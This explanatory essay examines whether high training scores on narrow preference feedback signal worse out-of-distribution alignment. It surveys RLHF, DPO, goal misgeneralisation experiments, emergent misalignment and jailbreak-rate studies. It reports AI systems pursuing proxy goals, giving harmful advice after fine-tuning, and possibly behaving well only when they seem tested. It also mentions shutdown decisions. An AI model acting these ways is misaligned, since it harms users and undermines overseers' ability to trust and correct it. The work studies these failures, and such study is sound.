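# Does a higher training reward from narrower feedback predict worse alignment?

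## How feedback becomes a training score, and what the warning sign claims

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. It learns to continue passages well, including many that are false, abusive or dangerous. To turn it into an assistant, developers then have people or other AI systems judge its answers, and use an algorithm to adjust the model towards the answers the judges preferred. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

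All such methods give developers a score to watch during training. But developers need to know the model's out-of-distribution alignment, which is how well it will keep to its intended values in situations unlike its training. One proposed warning sign of worse behaviour in new situations is a high score based on narrow judgements.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine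 of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of which of two responses a judge thought better are called preference data.

Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But they carry limited information, because the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some teams collect graded judgements ("much better", "slightly better") and then discard the grades before training. Raters also favour length, certain formats and agreement with their own opinions, and the model can learn those preferences along with the intended ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse refusals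 or formatting habits and little about subtle truthfulness. Raters also disagree with each other; InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

To turn comparisons into numbers, developers assume that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

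$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. A reward model is a neural network, often the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, that produces such a number for any response. Developers fit its parameters $\phi$ by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

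$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A model that cannot tell the two apart has a loss of about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the model puts every pair in the right order by a wide margin.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all predictions unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The size of the gap between two rewards depends on how much the raters agree. If 90% of them prefer one answer, the formula implies a gap of 2.2 points; if 70% do, the gap is 0.85. Like-minded raters therefore produce larger reward gaps before any policy training begins.

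### Training the policy

In the last stage the language model becomes the "policy", written $\pi$, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it so that its responses earn more reward. A penalty holds it near the model from which it started, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

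The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about seven when $\beta = 1$ and about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$.

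The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is most reliable on responses like those the judges saw. Training raises the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. Experimenters can't directly observe what people want at scale, so they often use a much stronger reward model as a stand-in and call its score the gold reward, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall.

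Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution above backwards: if the best policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the policy's own probabilities imply a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in any comparison. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

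$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the changes that training has made to the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. Minimising the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, and the updates are largest where the policy most strongly misranks the two responses. The policy still contains a proxy, and the developer now sees a loss, for which lower is better.

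Constitutional training moves much of the judging from people to a written set of principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using principles drawn at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. An AI judge then compared pairs of answers, also using a randomly drawn principle. The team combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, fitted a reward model to them and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for them. Claude uses it to generate training texts, conversations, responses and rankings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's training now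 combines documents about the constitution, demonstrations of good answers to hard questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments.

### What counts as a training score, and as narrow feedback

A training score is any measure of success on the data or reward used in training. At least four different numbers go by that description:

- Proxy reward: the average number that the reward model gives to the policy's responses. Bai and colleagues found that they could over-train against it. Some of their models became too harsh with harmful prompts, or attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.
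- Reward-model accuracy: the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher number. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers in the training set and 69.6% for the group left out.
- Preference loss: Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, saw the DPO loss drop almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o supplied the preferred responses and the model in training supplied the rejected ones. The models that came out were easier to trick into harmful answers than models whose loss had fallen slowly.
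- Pass rate on tests like the training cases: for example, how often a Claude model behaves well in staged dilemmas after training on dilemmas of the same structure, one of the things Kutasov and colleagues measured.

The first and third of these measures describe the policy, and the second describes the reward model that scores it, so they don't necessarily rise and fall together. The policy's rewards can keep rising even when the reward model is right 70% of the time. A claim that a run "scored high" is therefore unclear unless it names the measure.

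Breadth of feedback is no more of a single quantity than the score is. Feedback can be narrow in at least five respects.

| What varies | Narrow feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Few topics, tasks or languages | More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English |
| Response sources | One model writes every response | Wang and colleagues compared pairs from a single model with pairs from a pool of 11 |
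| Raters | A small or like-minded group | About 40 contractors, picked with a screening test, judged InstructGPT's answers |
| Principles | One rule behind every label | Bai and colleagues compared a single principle with random draws from 16 |
| Formats or environments | Only one kind of interaction | Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness environments were chats without tools, as Kutasov and colleagues report |

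InstructGPT's dataset was broad in some ways and narrow in others. Its prompts covered story writing, open questions, brainstorming, summaries and other tasks, but almost all were in one language, and one small workforce judged the answers. Breadth also doesn't always affect the score. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. Using all 16 to label comparisons seemed to make the reward model more robust, though this was a qualitative impression.

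### The claim, and what reliable prediction would take

Take two training runs that start from the same model. Let $S$ be the training score, $W$ the breadth of feedback in some named respect, and $O$ the out-of-distribution alignment. The claim is:

$$\text{if } S_1 > S_2 \text{ and } W_1 < W_2, \text{ then } O_1 < O_2$$

The claim is that if one of two runs has both a higher training score and narrower feedback, it will have worse out-of-distribution alignment. This prediction could hold even if the narrow feedback did not contribute to the worse alignment. It doesn't cover pairs in which the run with the higher score had the broader feedback.

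If the score is proxy reward and each run has its own reward model, the raw scores are in different units and can't be compared. Subtracting the starting model's reward on the same prompts removes the arbitrary constants, but it doesn't correct for the way like-minded raters stretch the scale. This stretching may account for some of the apparent link between narrow feedback and high reward. Scoring both runs on a common set of comparisons avoids the problem, but requires deciding which comparisons to include.

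A reliable warning sign would raise few false alarms, in which the flagged run turns out to be at least as well aligned as the other run in the pair. Developers who delay releases over false alarms will soon ignore the sign. It would also have few misses, in which one run is clearly worse but the sign doesn't flag it. The sign should also predict worse alignment better than narrower feedback does alone. If the run with narrower feedback is just as likely to be worse aligned when its score is lower as when its score is higher, the score adds nothing to the prediction.

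The effect would also have to survive control for three other things:

- Data size. Narrow datasets are often small ones, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gold reward a policy can gain depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the KL divergence it is allowed.
- Data quality. Kutasov and colleagues report consistent improvements from better-written training responses, so a careful narrow dataset may beat a careless broad one for reasons unrelated to breadth.
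- Amount of optimisation. Longer training tends to raise the proxy reward whatever the data, so a fair comparison takes both runs at the same KL divergence, or at least after the same training effort.

### Three failures behind a good score

A high score followed by bad behaviour has several possible explanations, including over-optimisation and overfitting, which is the one people often give. In overfitting, the model memorises its training examples, and its accuracy rises on them but falls on fresh examples of the same kind. In over-optimisation, Lambert writes, the model gets better at the proxy, including on new prompts. But the proxy was never quite the right measure. For example, a policy can learn to write long, confident answers because the reward model scores them highly, without memorising any training examples.

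Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as occurring when a model in a new situation still has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that agreed with the intended one during training. An agent that merely breaks down or acts at random does not count. In the standard example, from the video game CoinRun, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

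Language models can do the same with a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as $6 + 2$, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten dialogues were correct, but they didn't include a distinguishing case, a training situation in which following the shortcut (always ask something first) does worse than following the intended goal.

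Such cases have to come up often enough to matter. In a grid game from the same paper, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer games they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, but a policy that overvalued shields had still scored well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

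The three failures call for different checks. Held-out comparisons from the same source will expose overfitting. They can miss over-optimisation, because the policy now produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. Detecting it requires fresh judgements of the policy's current responses, or a gold reward. Goal misgeneralisation can pass both checks and appear only where the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased idea of reward. Improving the world model normally helps an agent generalise, but here it makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. A flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can also occur in the same system.

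Narrow feedback could contribute to any of these failures, and researchers can read the warning sign in three ways. The first is that the warning is real, because narrow feedback tends to leave out cases that would reveal a shortcut, so a high score may mean only that the model has learned one. The second is that researchers should look at which shortcuts the data rule out rather than how broad the data are, since added variety can introduce new shortcuts, as it did when Wang and colleagues mixed responses from several models. The third is that the training score is weak evidence either way, because two models can score alike in training and still behave quite differently in a situation neither has met.

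## The view that a high score on narrow data is a warning

On this view, a high score is a warning because narrow feedback tends to contain few cases that penalise a shortcut. A model that has learned a shortcut then earns nearly full reward, so training does little to correct it.

The score matters here as well as the narrowness of the data. A model that scores badly hasn't learned to do anything reliably, so in a new situation it will probably just blunder. A model with an excellent score has learned something that works on the training data. But if the intended goal and a shortcut would score equally well on that data, the score doesn't show which one the model learned.

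### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The clearest evidence comes from video games, where researchers can move the reward and watch what the agent does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the team put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

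The training levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin's position never changed, and only changing it could have distinguished the goal "get the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and doing so in more levels improved it further.

Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires some breadth in the training data. An agent trained on too few levels memorises simple sequences of actions and fails elsewhere. Only diverse training produces an agent skilful enough to pursue the wrong goal well. The dangerous data therefore vary in the ways that build skill but too little in the way that identifies the goal, and an overall measure of variety would not reveal the problem.

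Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds. They varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere, including places where they had never seen one.

Moving the target slightly was enough to correct the previous shortcut but not one in a maze, although both relied on position. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from one run to the next. The mouse's behaviour in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

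Agents can learn a shortcut that matches the goal only imperfectly. In another of the team's games, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so gathering every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest.

The agent's estimates of reward did not reveal its goal either. The training algorithm used a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward would follow from each position. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The team then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The agent had learned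 to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

### How little a shortcut can cost

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned the argument about rare distinguishing cases into a theorem. They consider a set of situations, or levels, with an intended goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal, where returns run from 0 to 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

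Training in practice stops near the best policy and rarely reaches it exactly. Suppose that it can end at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. Writing $V$ for the average return on the intended goal, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\pi_s$ for the policy that follows the shortcut:

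$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{train}}(\pi_s) \le \alpha, \qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi^*) - V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi_s) > \beta C$$

The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the proxy goal in every level, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that loses more than $C$ of the return on the intended goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is best for the proxy in those levels is also best for the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up only a share $\alpha$ of training, and the policy can lose at most 1, the whole return, in each of them, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

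For example, suppose that 2% of training cases and 90% of deployment cases are distinguishing, and that the shortcut loses more than 0.8 in each of them. In training it loses at most 0.02 overall, so a process that stops within 0.02 of the best return could end with the shortcut. In deployment it loses more than 0.72 overall.

Removing the distinguishing cases raises the score without changing the policy. Suppose the best return is 1 in every case, and a policy that follows the shortcut earns this except in the distinguishing cases, where it earns just under 0.2. If those cases make up 2% of the training data, its training return is about $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.984$. If the developer then deletes them, perhaps because raters disagreed about them, the same policy has a training return of 1, while its return in deployment is still about 0.28.

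A policy that follows the intended goal scores 1 with or without those cases. After the deletion, a score of 1 no longer rules out the shortcut, but the policy itself is no worse. A developer who saw the higher score on narrower data and concluded that alignment had fallen would be wrong. The higher score would be a sign of worse alignment only if the narrower data also made training more likely to end at the shortcut.

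The theorem doesn't settle that, because it proves only that a bad policy exists among those that score well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. To see what happens in practice, they trained agents in three small grid worlds. Distinguishing levels made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels, with baselines where none or all of the levels were distinguishing. When the share was below some threshold, standard training on a fixed mix of levels produced agents that competently pursued the proxy goal. The threshold differed tenfold between the grid worlds, as the table shows alongside the earlier game results.

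| Task | Shortcut | What corrected the learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved in some levels | Run to the end | Random coins in 2% of levels brought a large improvement |
| CoinRun, coin moved near the end | Run to the end | Coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level |
| Maze with cheese near one corner | Go to the corner | Cheese anywhere in a quite large region |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% distinguishing levels |
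| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% distinguishing levels |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% distinguishing levels |

There is no universal threshold here for developers to use. Much longer training also made agents slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish. The rare levels there still penalised the shortcut, so further optimisation could respond to that penalty. Without such levels, there would have been no penalty to respond to. The same rise in the score can therefore be a sign of greater robustness or no evidence either way, depending on what the training data contain.

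### Searching for the missing cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to stop training on a fixed mix of levels and have an adversary choose them. The adversary looks for regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the policy gets. The policy learns to make the largest regret that the adversary can find as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

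Here $\theta$ is a level and $\Lambda$ is the mix of levels that the adversary picks. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary picks more of those mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

The guarantee for this objective is much stronger. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every deployment mix of the same levels. This is because a policy that observes which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on average over any mix.

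Practical versions only approximate the adversary, by estimating regret and storing levels where it seems high. When 1% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, every version the team tried produced agents that learned the intended goal, while standard training didn't. The most powerful version could also edit levels and was given the true best return for each. It worked in all three grid worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In Keys and Chests, however, the same editing method did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best return from experience. Agents rarely got a high return in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method could not reliably estimate how much better they could have done.

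The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can reach, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. In a grid world, it is easy to check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. With language models, the reward model is least reliable on unusual responses, and regret is measured against the best achievable answer, which nobody knows for most prompts. An adversary searching for high regret could therefore easily find the reward model's mistakes instead of the policy's.

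### When the shortcut fits the data better

In these games, a policy that follows the shortcut can earn at most as much reward as one that follows the goal, but training may still produce it if it is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, because a shortcut may rely on simpler features or bring reward more often. With a reward model, accidental patterns in the preference data can also make a wrong reward fit better than the right one.

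Shah and colleagues describe a toy case where an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. Her true reward for a flight is $-5$ per stop, $-3$ for flying at night and $-1$ per unit of cost. On each of two occasions, she chose a non-stop night flight over two flights with a stop, which gives four comparisons. An assistant that assigns $-5$ per stop, $+2$ for flying at night and $+1$ per unit of cost predicts all four correctly, but on a later list of flights it books the one Alice would like least.

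The right and wrong rewards are equally accurate on the four comparisons, but Alice's true reward has an average Bradley–Terry loss of about 0.15, while the wrong one has a loss of about 0.001. In three of the comparisons Alice happened to take the more expensive flight, and in two of them hers was the only night flight. A reward that gives higher scores to expensive night flights therefore separates the pairs by wider margins. The wrong reward's weights are no larger overall, so a difference in scale doesn't explain the gap. A developer who picked the reward model with the better training score would pick the wrong one.

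One more comparison that distinguishes the two rewards would reverse the result. If Alice also chose a daytime non-stop flight costing 5 over a night-time one costing 8, the average loss would be about 0.12 for her true reward and 1.0 for the wrong one. Most coincidences of this kind will cancel out in a large dataset. But a pattern won't cancel out if it runs through all the data, for instance because one small group of raters judged every pair or one model wrote every response.

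Shah and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened to InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They speculate that its feedback came mostly from innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earn the same reward. But OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so a simpler explanation is that they preferred answers like this one and the model learned what the feedback rewarded. Shah and colleagues deliberately built many of their examples to show the failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little information about how often it happens.

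### Language models that learned bad examples well

More systematic evidence on language models comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how this misbehaviour relates to the loss on the narrow training data, which is a training score as the term is used here.

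The researchers fine-tuned Phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on datasets covering insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, car maintenance and chemistry. AI judges then scored the models' answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100, using 24 questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 questions like those people commonly ask. In most cases, broad misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell, meaning that models behaved worse elsewhere as they learned the narrow data better.

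A model might conceivably learn the narrow data equally well without the broad damage. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the financial data several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, and searched for pairs in which the run with the lower loss also behaved better. The largest advantage they found on the 24 questions was 16 to 17 points, but that was probably noise from so small a test. On the 320 harmful-topic questions it shrank to about 2 points. Across these runs, lower loss went with worse behaviour, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 on the harmful topics and 0.51 on 200 everyday questions. The squared correlations imply that loss accounted for more than half of the variation between runs on harmful topics but only about a quarter on everyday questions.

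The loss also doesn't predict where the bad behaviour will appear. For that, Zhang and colleagues used activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it reads a prompt. They recorded the activations for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning and measured them along 150 random directions. A simple statistical model used these measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation between questions, so some of the pattern was already present before fine-tuning began. The predictor helps identify vulnerable questions for a particular fine-tuned model, but it can't test whether a new dataset is dangerous, because fitting it requires scores from a model that has already gone through the training.

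Most of this data was bad by design. A model that learns well from examples of reckless financial advice has learned to give bad advice, so a developer with good feedback may reasonably think the result doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues also varied how well the models learned each dataset, but not how broad it was. Their results support one half of the warning, that a better score on narrow data can predict worse behaviour, when the data is harmful.

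The chemistry data are a partial exception. The team took real questions from an online forum and paired each with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Both versions produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, but the harm doesn't have to come from a shortcut, since narrow fine-tuning of any sort can also weaken a model's earlier safety training.

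### Good examples that do harm elsewhere

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested good data directly. They built three training sets of about 1,000 questions and answers, each appropriate in its own setting, and removed the few that an AI judge considered misaligned. Each set came with 1,000 test questions from a related setting where the same behaviour would be wrong:

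- Gender: training on selecting animals by sex in farming and breeding, then questions about equality between people.
- Privacy: training on keeping and sharing research data, then questions about personal data, such as that of mobile app users.
- Physical safety: training on factual accounts of risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, then questions about human safety.

In one of the privacy examples, the advice is that a wildlife survey should keep its raw sound recordings because later analysis might pick up faint calls. The matching test question is about a smart-home service that wants to keep background sounds from people's homes. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered that the service must get explicit consent. Afterwards, it recommended keeping the raw audio and noted that background noise can reveal when someone is at home, but it added that the homeowner should control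 the archive.

Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Misaligned answers became more common in all twelve combinations of model and topic.

| Topic | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
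| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

Bad examples can't explain these increases, because the training answers were correct. The training data lacked a case where the same behaviour would be wrong. The damage was also mostly local. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave more than 2% misaligned answers. A developer who ran only general alignment tests would probably have missed the problem. Such tests can also miss conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its bad training examples.

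Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which helped the behaviour carry over. When they reworded the test questions to share as few words as possible with the training data, the rates fell but stayed higher than before training. They also tested for the effect using Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, from which they picked 391 harmless examples of choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers to questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. The effect is therefore not limited to synthetic data. But the researchers had to search for the right examples, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would cause the problem.

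The training and test questions produced similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly the two shifted. To test whether the similarity was a cause of misalignment, Bakman and colleagues artificially reduced it during training. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, but the models also fitted their training data less closely, with an average final loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 for normal training. So on identical data, the runs with the better score were usually worse aligned. However, the intervention specifically targeted the test topic, so the weaker fit may have been a side effect rather than the reason alignment improved.

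### Broader training as a remedy

If missing cases are the problem, adding them should help, and it did in Bakman and colleagues' experiments. They mixed correct answers from the test topic into the 1,000 training examples. Twenty-five were enough to remove the gender effect, and 50 were enough to return privacy answers to their original level. For physical safety, the Llama models needed 10 and the Qwen models 50. These additions made up between 1% and 5% of the training data, within the range that corrected the agents in the grid worlds.

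General safety data helped far less. The team added up to 4,000 safe answers from a dataset covering 19 categories of harm, which made the training set five times as large and much more varied but didn't reliably reduce the privacy problem. Few of the extra examples showed the models where the newly learned behaviour should stop.

The same reasoning supports broader alignment training for general-purpose models. Most of their feedback concerns everyday requests, but the most worrying decisions are rare ones, such as whether to accept shutdown or what to do with unexpected access to power. Developers could add feedback on those decisions instead of hoping that good conduct in small tasks will carry over. They could also vary the tools, conversation length and incidental details around each decision, so that the model can't tie good behaviour to one kind of conversation. If a few per cent of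 the training data is enough, this needn't take much extra work.

It is hard to know what to add. In CoinRun, the missing variation in the coin's position is obvious once someone points it out, but a conversation can vary in countless ways, and no one has a reliable method for finding the variations that matter. Bakman and colleagues could supply the right 50 examples because they had chosen the vulnerable topic, whereas a developer with a new dataset would first have to find the vulnerable topics. Scenarios about rare decisions may also look staged, and a model could then learn to behave well only when it seems to be in a test.

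## The view that breadth is the wrong thing to count

A dataset can become more varied and easier to exploit at the same time. If answers from a new source have a recognisable style and usually win the comparisons, a model can score well by learning that style. On this view, what matters is whether an irrelevant feature predicts which answer wins, and counting topics, raters or sources doesn't reveal this.

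*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) gave an early hint that narrower outputs can go with good generalisation. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on those and on news articles. They also tested models trained to follow instructions. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, most clearly on unfamiliar instructions with several steps, but its summaries of the same post were much more alike. In summarisation, both methods lost about the same amount of quality in the move from Reddit to news, so RLHF was better but not more robust. The team measured the variety of the models' outputs but didn't vary the breadth of the feedback, which later work examined.

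### Safer models from their own answers

The strongest case for narrower feedback comes from *More is Less*, in which Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Then they ran DPO on answers to 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. All runs used the same prompts and differed only in the answers and the method for choosing the preferred one.

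The team tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak. The requests are plain, such as asking for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, so the test measures willingness to comply more than resistance to clever attacks. The table gives the average and range of jailbreak rates across the six models.

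| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best, picked by a reward model | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset's preferred answer | Original dataset's rejected answer | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
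| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's answer | Model's own answer | 55% | 33–69% |
| Original dataset's preferred answer | Model's own answer | 57% | 31–69% |

All six models were safest after training on their own answers. The team found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset. When they repeated the comparison with general prompts, the methods hardly differed on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the damage seems specific to safety.

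The number of sources doesn't predict the result. Training on a single source produced the safest models, and training on pairs that compared another source's answers with the model's own produced the least safe. The pool of 11 sources did better on average than the pool of six.

The training score was misleading too. Loss fell almost instantly on the GPT-4o pairs but stayed fairly high and declined slowly on the model's own answers, so the suspiciously good score came from the more varied sources. A developer who was suspicious of narrow data rather than very fast success would have worried about the wrong run.

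The comparison isn't entirely fair to the three worst methods. They used no reward model to check the answers and chose the winner by its source alone. After safety fine-tuning, a model's own answer may well be a sound refusal, but these methods would still mark it as rejected. The fairer comparison is among the three methods that used a reward model, which averaged 14%, 22% and 28%.

Even that gap depends on how jailbreaks are counted. Wang and colleagues also used a cruder method, which searches for stock refusal phrases. By that count, the 11-model pool did at least as well as the model's own answers for all six models. For one Mistral model, the jailbreak rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own answers. A keyword count can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a jailbreak, so GPT-4o's grades are probably more accurate. Still, the advantage of a model's own answers over a large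 pool is less certain than the failure of the methods that choose answers by their source.

### When the source gives away the label

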